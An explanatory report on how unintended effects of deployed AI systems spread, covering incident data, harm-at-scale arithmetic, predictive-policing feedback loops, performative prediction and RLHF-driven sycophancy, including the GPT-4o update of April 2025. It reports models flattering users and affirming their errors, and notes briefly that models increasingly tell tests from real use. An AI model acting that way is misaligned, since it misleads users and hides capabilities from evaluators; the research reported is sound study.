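# How unintended effects of deployed AI systems spread, and how well they can be assessed before release

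## What unintended effects are and why scale matters

An unintended effect of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a consequence of its use that neither the developer (the organisation that built it) nor the deployer (the organisation that put it to use) was aiming for, whether or not either foresaw it. Such effects range from a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine to a slow change in how much a country's newspapers earn. All technologies have unintended effects, but those of AI matter more than usual because a handful of services each reach hundreds of millions of people, and because a system that responds to almost any request is hard to test against everything people will ask of it.

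*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collects 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The paper opens with two from November 2024 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had no evident reason to want. In one, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their revenue and press freedom.

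The Turkish case is also an example of *propagation*, the spread of an effect beyond the place where it first arose, to other people, systems or times. A change in how a search engine ranked pages reduced the outlets' readership and then threatened their income, though the outlets were not the ones searching. Earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues review found that the people harmed in AI incidents are often third parties rather than the system's users.

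### Intention and foresight

Deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to write scam messages, is a separate subject. The developer did not want that result, but the fraudster did and will look for a way round each new safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI in a similar way. It separates malicious use from malfunctions, such as unreliable output, and from systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market or on people's capacity to decide for themselves. Unintended effects in the sense used here fall mostly under malfunctions and systemic risks.

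An effect can be unintended even if the developer foresaw it. A developer that releases a chatbot knowing it will sometimes state falsehoods has accepted them for the sake of a useful product, but they are still unintended because the developer would prefer to eliminate them. Other unintended effects surprise everyone. Better forecasting can help prevent only these surprises. When a company foresees a harm and releases the system anyway, preventing that harm requires changing the company's judgement or incentives.

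The classic analysis of the surprises is by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* in 1936. Merton wrote about human action in general, and he warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are always bad ones. He then set out five reasons why people fail to foresee what their actions will bring about:

- **Ignorance.** People often lack the knowledge that a forecast would need. Merton added that this can be perfectly sensible, since time and effort spent on predicting are not available for anything else.
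- **Error.** People misjudge the situation, commonly by assuming that what worked before will work again in changed circumstances.
- **Immediate interest.** Someone may want the intended result so badly that they do not consider what else will follow.
- **Basic values.** People may act from a sense of duty without weighing consequences at all. Merton's example came from Max Weber's work on Protestant asceticism, in which hard work and thrift piled up the wealth that wore the asceticism away.
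- **Self-defeating prediction.** A public forecast can change the behaviour that it was about. Marx predicted the growing misery of workers, and socialist agitation on the strength of that prediction helped them to organise against it.

Of the causes of unintended effects that Merton lists, only ignorance and error are plainly a lack of knowledge. A company that rushes a release to match a competitor is closer to what he calls immediacy of interest, in which people focus on the result they want and disregard other effects. A better forecast might not slow that company down.

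AI companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission give a rough indication of how much they foresee, because listed companies must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would think important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to filings by type of risk. Alphabet had disclosed the type behind the Gemini incident beforehand, but it didn't disclose the type that affected the Turkish outlets before or after. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, half belonged to a risk type that the company never disclosed. The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures but only 2% of what the researchers class as social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. This is weak evidence about foresight, because a company may foresee a harm to outsiders and leave it out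 because it doesn't threaten shareholders. The researchers themselves interpret the gap as reflecting who bears the harm.

### Models, systems, deployments and updates

A *model* is a very large collection of numbers, with a procedure for combining them with an input, such as a question or photograph, to produce an output. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit a body of examples. Because programmers do not write the resulting behaviour themselves, they cannot look up what the model will do in a case that nobody has tried.

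A *system* is what people use, meaning the model and whatever the developer or deployer has put around it, such as standing instructions, filters, access to web search and a screen to type into. One model can be used in a homework helper, an insurer's claims desk and a programming tool, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies frequently adapt general-purpose models to particular fields in this way. *Deployment* means putting a system to real use, including inside the company that built it. A laboratory whose staff let a new model write their software has deployed that model, even if the public has never heard of it.

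An *update* replaces some part of a system. The developer may retrain the model, reword its instructions, loosen a filter or put a different model behind the same product name. Most people use AI services over the internet, with the model running on servers that the developer controls or rents, so users have nothing to install. Once the developer changes what runs on those servers, every user's next request goes to the new version. If a carmaker fits a bad brake part, by contrast, the faulty cars reach the road over months or years and return to the garage one at a time.

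Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives an example of how much a single decision can change. From 9 October 2026, free accounts in the Gemini app lost access to the Flash and Pro models, leaving only Flash-Lite. Google's help pages gave no reason. That change was deliberate, but a fault can reach users in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI's update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users.

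Not every update reaches all users at once. A developer can send an update to a small share of users first, and business customers can often stay on an older version. Some developers publish a model's numerical weights for anyone to download. Copies of these "open-weight" models don't change until whoever holds them replaces them, so neither good nor bad updates reach their users before then.

### The arithmetic of scale

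A simple formula gives a first estimate of the harm that a fault does before anyone corrects it:

**harmful events before correction = uses per day × failure rate × days until the fault is found and fixed**

In symbols, *H* = *n* × *p* × *T*. The failure rate *p* is the share of uses that end in a harmful event. The *exposure*, *n* × *T*, is the number of uses (or, in some counts, people affected) while the fault remains uncorrected.

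In a hypothetical example, an assistant is used 100 million times a day and has a fault that causes harm once in every 100,000 uses. The fault causes 1,000 harmful events a day, and 20,000 in the 20 days it takes to find and fix. Halving the failure rate before release would reduce the total to 10,000, and so would finding and fixing the original fault in 10 days.

Halving the total time therefore has the same effect as halving the failure rate. If the 20 days consisted of 16 to notice the fault and 4 to repair it, halving only the time to notice would leave 12 days and 12,000 events. When a developer can restore the previous version of a service within hours, nearly all of *T* is the time it takes to notice the fault.

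A fault this rare will probably get through testing. A team that tries the assistant 10,000 times before release should expect 0.1 harmful events, and has about a 90% chance of seeing none. After release, the public uses the assistant 10,000 times in about nine seconds.

### How many people use these services

The largest real services are bigger than the invented one. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet reported in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* has the best collection of figures for the other assistants and compares their growth with that of social media. ChatGPT took about 44 months from launch to reach a billion users, compared with 103 for Facebook.

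| Service | Users | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | Company figure, September 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion a month | Company figure, October 2026 (Rijo) |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | Company figure, May 2025 (The News in Data) |
| Claude | about 245 million a month | Estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, May 2026 (The News in Data) |
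| Grok | 117 million a month | SpaceX's stock-market filing, as of March 2026 (The News in Data) |

The rows are not fully comparable, because a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one and outside estimates can be well below a company's own. In May 2026, Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google announced 900 million.

The formula requires the number of uses rather than the number of users. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that in mid-2025 some 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second. If the average user still sends as many messages, 1.2 billion weekly users would send over 4 billion a day. Even at the 2025 volume, a fault that caused harm once in a million messages would cause it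 2,500 times a day.

These counts also leave out a good deal of indirect use. Someone who deals with an insurer's automated claims desk, for example, may not know whose model is behind it. CTV News reported OpenAI's announcement in 2026 that its models reach more than two million businesses, many of which have customers of their own. Businesses that build a model into their own software connect to it through a programming interface, where traffic is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its interfaces earlier in 2026, and Alphabet reported nearly 32 billion in October, according to Rijo.

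### Where the formula fails

The formula treats harmful events as independent of one another and the failure rate as constant. Neither assumption is safe.

Whether failures are independent does not affect the average number of harmful events, but it strongly affects how they cluster. In the invented example, if each use fails or succeeds regardless of the others, nearly every day brings between 900 and 1,100 harmful events, and hospitals, courts or helplines can prepare for that load. A fault that did nothing for 99,999 days and then spoiled all 100 million uses on a single day would have the same average of 1,000 a day. Nobody could prepare for it in the same way, and the people affected could not turn to one another for help. The average also does not show who is affected. A rate of one in 100,000 overall may mean one in 100 for a group that accounts for a thousandth of all uses, such as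 speakers of a language that was rare in the training data.

If the failure rate grows over time, however, correcting the fault in half the time prevents more harm than halving the initial failure rate. Suppose the daily number of harmful events starts at 1,000, as before, but doubles every five days. Over 20 days, the total is about 100,000 instead of 20,000. Halving the initial failure rate reduces the total to about 50,000, while correcting the fault in half the time reduces it to about 20,000.

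The factors also depend on each other, because rarer faults take longer to notice. Suppose a developer acts only after a certain number of complaints, and a fixed share of the people harmed complain. Halving the failure rate then doubles the wait, so the total harm before the developer acts is the same. The formula also misses some harms that don't occur as separate events. No single search result harmed a Turkish newspaper, so there was no failed use to count.

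Three mechanisms do most of the damage to the assumptions of independence and a constant rate:

- **Feedback:** a system's outputs change the data, people or rewards that shape its later outputs, so the failure rate moves with use.
- **Replication:** many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that err alike, so the same case goes wrong everywhere at once.
- **Dependence:** other systems need the AI system or act on its outputs, so one failure sets off more.

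*Ex ante* assessment tries to predict, before release, which effects a system is likely to have, on whom and how severely, in order to decide whether to release it, change it or hold it back. It includes tests, simulations and the documented procedure known as an impact assessment. *Ex post* measures, such as monitoring and withdrawal, come after release. In the formula, ex ante work mostly lowers the failure rate, and ex post work mostly shortens the time to correction. Ex ante assessment has recently become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

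## Prediction systems that change the data they learn from

A prediction system can pass its tests before release and then become wrong because of the release. People act on its predictions, their actions change what happens or what someone records, and the developer trains the next version on the result. Predictive policing is a clear example of such a feedback loop. Software forecasts where crime will occur, and a police force sends patrols there:

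1. The software forecasts the most crime where the police have recorded the most crime.
2. The police send more patrols to those places.
3. Officers on patrol notice and record offences that would have left no trace elsewhere.
4. The new records join the data behind the next forecast.

A district with few patrols therefore looks quiet whether or not it is.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this loop in the policing of drug offences in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and applied rates of drug use from a 2011 national health survey. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of Oakland.

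The researchers then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders described it as race-neutral. It would still have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

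That first run had no feedback loop, because the extra patrols did not add to the records. The algorithm passed on a bias that was already in them. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm had sent patrols, and fed the additions back into the algorithm. The forecasts for targeted areas then kept moving further from those for other areas. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what follows if patrols raise the recorded crime rate, but not how much they raise it.

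One objection was that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The distinction still matters for other offences. A burglary victim usually has a reason to call the police, whereas a drug sale often enters the record only if an officer sees it.

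### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day follows the same rules:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back.
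2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour.

A district's chance of a visit therefore equals its share of recorded crime. Ensign and colleagues want its share of patrols to match its share of actual crime.

Suppose that the two districts have equal crime rates, so that a patrol in either finds a crime half the time, but that past policing has left 60 records from A and 40 from B. Suppose also that 100 patrols go out each week, split in proportion to the records. In the first week, 60 go to A and find 30 crimes, while 40 go to B and find 20. The record now stands at 90 to 60, so A's share is still 60%. On average, each later week also adds 30 records from A and 20 from B, so the data continue to appear to confirm that A has 50% more crime than B.

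Although the districts are the same, nothing in the process steers the split toward 50/50. Chance can move it, mostly early on. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 of the other colour, A's share will most likely end up between 50% and 70%. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

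Now suppose that patrols find a crime 30% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, so A should get 60% of the patrols. The record starts out even, at 50 each. The average course is as follows:

| Week | Patrols to A, of 100 | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | A's share of the record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 52.0% |
| 2 | 52 | 15.6 | 9.6 | 53.7% |
| 3 | 53.7 | 16.1 | 9.3 | 55.1% |
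| 8 | 59.2 | 17.8 | 8.2 | 60.0% |

The split is correct after eight weeks, but A's share keeps rising, reaching 75% in a little over a year and then moving towards 100%. This happens because a patrol in A is more likely to produce a record, and each record attracts more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with the higher crime rate eventually receives every patrol, even if the rates are 10% and 11%.

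The proof describes the long-run outcome, which can take a very long time to reach when districts differ only slightly. With rates of 10% and 11% and 50 records each, it would take about 67,000 patrols for the busier district to reach a 60% share, ignoring chance variation. Discarding old records speeds up the process because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues included this in their Oakland simulation by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The district with the most records started with 609 balls and a randomly chosen district started with 7, although their estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. The first district should have received 61% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

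Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the model's formula gives the first district about 66% of the patrols instead of the correct 61%, a modest error compared with giving it 100%. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, but Lum and Isaac point out that reporting varies with how much a community trusts the police.

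#### Discounting what patrols were there to see

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discounting each discovered crime according to how likely police were to be there. They add a newly discovered crime to the record with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of patrols. In the example with equal crime rates, the force keeps 40% of the 30 crimes found in A and 60% of the 20 found in B, or 12 from each. The record becomes 72 for A and 52 for B, so A's share falls from 60% to 58%, then to 57% the following week, and continues towards 50%. When crime rates differ, crimes are added in the ratio of the true rates, however patrols are currently split.

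A force could instead keep all its records and divide each district's count by that district's share of patrols, which would have the same effect. Both 30 ÷ 0.6 and 20 ÷ 0.4 equal 50. Survey statisticians have long used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, for samples in which some people were more likely to be picked than others.

The correction changes the algorithm's inputs, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares, while the uncorrected ones missed those shares and varied widely from run to run.

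However, the correction accounts only for where officers patrolled, so if they search more people per patrol in A than in B, the corrected record will still exaggerate crime in A. No weighting can recover information about a district that patrols never visit. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries and reports track true crime rates, and they acknowledge that their solution may not work otherwise.

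### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory of such loops. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Standard machine-learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a *distribution map*, D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model whose adjustable numbers are θ. The data therefore depend on which model is deployed.

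A one-line version of the bank example shows what retraining does. Suppose the bank predicts that θ per cent of a certain group will default, and that the average default rate is then

**10 + aθ**

The 10 is the rate measured before deployment, and *a* is the strength of the effect. If the bank retrains to minimise squared error, its new prediction is the average it has just observed.

With *a* = 0.5, the first model predicts 10%, and 15% of customers default. The second predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. Each retraining halves the gap to 20%, where the predictions settle because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The forecasts are then exactly right and retraining no longer changes them, but they cause half of the defaults. A test on data from before deployment would have favoured the model that predicts 10%.

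When *a* is above 1, each correction causes a larger error than the one it removes. In practice, factors outside the formula would limit the errors, since a default rate can't exceed 100% and customers can stop borrowing.

| *a* | Successive predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | settles at 20 |
| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 … | diverges |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 … | settles at about 6.7 |
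| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 … | alternates for ever |

#### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single point, from any start, if

**ε < γ/β**

- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how strongly the data react to the model. If θ changes by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε units. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
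- **β (smoothness)** limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. The loss is the measure of error that training minimises, and its slope with respect to θ tells the training procedure which way to adjust. A one-unit change in the data, or in θ, changes that slope by at most β.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the minimum curvature of the loss. With a large γ, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best setting, so the data pin the model down firmly.

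Changing θ by one unit moves the data by at most ε. This changes the slope by at most εβ and so moves the best setting by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from its resting place by at most that amount. For the bank's squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of *a*, so this condition holds when *a* lies between −1 and 1.

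Past that limit, or if the loss is not smooth and strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge, though it doesn't always. This limits the theorem's practical use because real learning problems are rarely convex throughout, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Later researchers have proved convergence under conditions that suit neural networks better, such as conditions on the model's outputs instead of its parameters.

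Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. The case of *a* = −1 gives an idea of why. A bank that averages all the default rates it has seen since deployment predicts 10, then 0, then 5, and stays at 5. Averaging would slow the runaway at *a* = 1.1 but not stop it.

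#### Stable and optimal models

The 20% prediction at which the bank settles is a *stable point*, meaning that the model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces. An *optimal point* is a model with the lowest possible error when each model is measured on the data that its own deployment produces. The bank's stable point is not optimal. If a default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0, predicting 20% matches the average but leaves an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because each customer either defaults or doesn't. If the bank predicted 0 instead, 10% would default and the error would be 0.10, the lowest possible. That forecast is too low, but its error is smaller because it causes fewer defaults.

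The optimal model can also make outcomes more extreme. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin, and the same calculation works for two groups of people. Suppose an outcome would occur for 60% of one group and 40% of the other without a prediction, and that a published prediction shifts the real rate by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%, in the same direction. The stable model predicts 63.3% and 36.7%, which match the real rates. The optimal model predicts 70% and 30%, while the real rates turn out to be 65% and 35%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.230 against 0.232, because it pushes the two groups further towards the extremes, where outcomes are easier to predict.

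A video platform can reduce its prediction errors by learning what viewers like or by making their tastes more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call the second approach *steering*, as opposed to learning. In this theory, "optimal" means having the lowest error, or the lowest value of whatever else the developer chose to minimise, so an optimal model may leave the people it makes predictions about worse off. Stability doesn't show that they are better off either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that arrive never give a reason to change the model.

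### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A performative prediction is *self-fulfilling* when *a* is positive, because forecasting more of something brings about more of it. When *a* is negative, the prediction is *self-defeating*, like Marx's forecast of growing misery in Merton's list. Similarly, a navigation app that reports a clear road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up.

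The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because forecasts change the outcomes they predict. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that if outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after publication. Sudden jumps can rule this out. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists.

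Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions mislead a developer in opposite ways. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment as a result, the patient dies and the data record the prediction as correct. Retraining then raises the predicted risk of death for similar patients. The other model predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If a high score leads to extra care that keeps a patient at home, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Retraining then lowers the scores of similar patients, who may not get the extra care.

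The self-fulfilling error is harder to catch because people usually check a forecast by seeing whether it came true. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that when predictions affect only outcomes, not people's characteristics, a developer can always find predictions that match the results. This holds even when outcomes respond in jumps, because the predictions can be partly random. He also proves that a model can match the results perfectly and explain none of the variation in them. For example, if any published probability came true, predicting 50% for everyone would be accurate on average but would make every case a coin toss. Predicting 100% for everyone would be just as accurate on average and would also be right about each person.

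### Evidence from outside simulations

Researchers have studied these loops far more thoroughly in theory than through measurement. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real data change under a range of deployed models. A company observes only the data that arise under the model it chose, and people may take years to react, as when rejected borrowers rearrange their finances before applying again. Most experiments therefore combine real records with simulated reactions. Perdomo and colleagues did this with credit data, using a formula for how applicants would alter their applications. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and concluded that researchers have tested many proposed remedies only on theoretical models or synthetic data.

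The clearest measured effect that Fybish and Susnjak cite is in medicine, where studies have found that self-fulfilling expectations in resuscitation decisions affect whether patients survive. This is good evidence that a prognosis can help cause a death, but the studies do not examine what happens when a model is retrained on data that includes those deaths.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from people's searches, may be an example of a complete feedback loop. It over-predicted flu from 2011 to 2014. According to Lum and Isaac, many people blame changes to Google's own recommendations, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to users who were not ill. Flu Trends then counted those searches as signs of flu. This explanation fits the mechanism well, but it was proposed after the event and does not rest on a controlled comparison.

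*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 target boxes, and whether an algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes was randomised each day. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's days. Reported crime in the algorithm's boxes was also higher, and the number of arrests per reported crime was no higher than in the analyst's boxes. The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two.

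Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, but random assignment makes their experiment better evidence than any simulation on whether the algorithm led to more biased arrests than an analyst did. The experiment provides little evidence about the feedback loop. The algorithm used burglaries and car crime reported to the police, so the extra arrests did not feed into later forecasts. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated at random within the same divisions, so a slow distortion of the crime record could have affected both alike. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests, or offences that officers have discretion to pursue. Drug offences, the subject of the Oakland simulation, are a clear example.

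## Feedback loops between language models and their users

Crime forecasts influence where police make arrests, and the records of those arrests feed into later forecasts. A chatbot's answers feed back to its developer in more ways. Users rate the answers, publish them as text that later models learn from, and bring opinions they picked up from the chatbot into their own work. In each case a small initial error can grow, although the evidence is much better for some of these loops than for others.

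### Approval as a training signal

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers more highly and were more willing to use that model again.

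Those ratings matter because developers train on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure is as follows:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices.
3. The developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point.

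Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when step 3 makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability changes according to

**new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)**

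where *r* is the answer's score and β is the *optimisation pressure*, or how strongly training favours a high score over staying close to the original model. Agreement with the false belief increases exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections. When the pressure is weak, it is enough to compare the average scores.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time. The standard reward model sets the difference between the two answers' scores to the logarithm of the raters' odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The model agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 36% at β = 2 and 65% at β = 5, even though the raters' preference stays the same. A model that starts out agreeing only 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the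 time at β = 5.

Agreeing answers can have a lower average score than a correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. If nine agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time but a tenth wins only 1% of the time, the tenth answer's score is low enough to pull the agreeing answers' average below the correction's score. Strong optimisation can still favour agreement, since a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate the average of e^(βr).

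Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

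Shapira and colleagues propose, but did not test, subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.405 would hold agreement at 20%. The developer would need a reliable detector of such answers, since training against an unreliable one may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button, because that person may share the misconception.

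#### Other sources of sycophancy

Human raters do not always favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three collections of human preferences. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often, but by only 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. On mistaken moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. In Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries, raters chose the less agreeable answer more often on such claims, by 2.3 points. How strongly ratings reward agreement therefore depends a good deal on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

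Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from rules or AI models could avoid raters' biases, but experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues give reason for caution. They had an AI model write grading instructions for 20 admirable values they chose as likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even of factual errors. A small model trained to satisfy such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the same model trained on instructions that favoured the opposite values. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Giving 14 finished models a short profile of the user had a larger effect, adding 7 points on average without retraining.

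Some sycophancy also develops before the reward stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. These models mostly did not abandon a correct answer when the user objected, but every later version showed this behaviour. It appeared when models learned to imitate sample answers, before any training on preferences, and in one model family the preference stage reduced it. Rewards can amplify sycophancy, but removing a bias from the rewards would not remove all of it.

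### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of approval pushing a deployed model towards sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, the updated model flattered people and also encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

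The update combined several changes that OpenAI had developed and tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

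Suppose the main training signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer, and each of three changes to the training adds 0.4. With one change the flattering answer still loses 0.6 points, and with two it loses 0.2, but with all three it gains 0.2. Training that used to discourage flattery now encourages it, and testing each change separately would not have revealed the reversal.

OpenAI did review the combined model before launch. These were the main checks:

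| Check | Outcome | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | A loss of skill in mathematics, coding or general chat | A rise in sycophancy, which no launch test measured |
| Safety evaluations | Did not stop the launch | Help for malicious users, or bad answers about suicide or health | Harm to ordinary users from too much agreement |
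| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | An unexpected change in the model's manner | How often the change occurred, or its effect over weeks of use |
| A/B test, comparing the old and new models on a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model | Whether users approved of the answers and kept using the model | Whether they approved because the answers were better or because they were more flattering |

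The A/B test offered little protection because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. If training raises approval by making answers more flattering, a comparison of approval will favour the flattering model, and adding more users will only increase confidence in the misleading result. A longer test with other measures might have worked better. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

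The expert testers were the only check that picked up the problem. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few subjective impressions against good test results, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers' impressions could not have shown how serious the problem was, but they were a good reason to run a more specific test before launch.

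Such a test would have needed careful design. The experiment by Shapira and colleagues measures whether a model accepts false statements, but a model that rejects them could still praise a reckless plan. Lack of knowledge, the first of Merton's reasons for unforeseen consequences, explains little here. According to OpenAI, its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had yet become part of the launch process.

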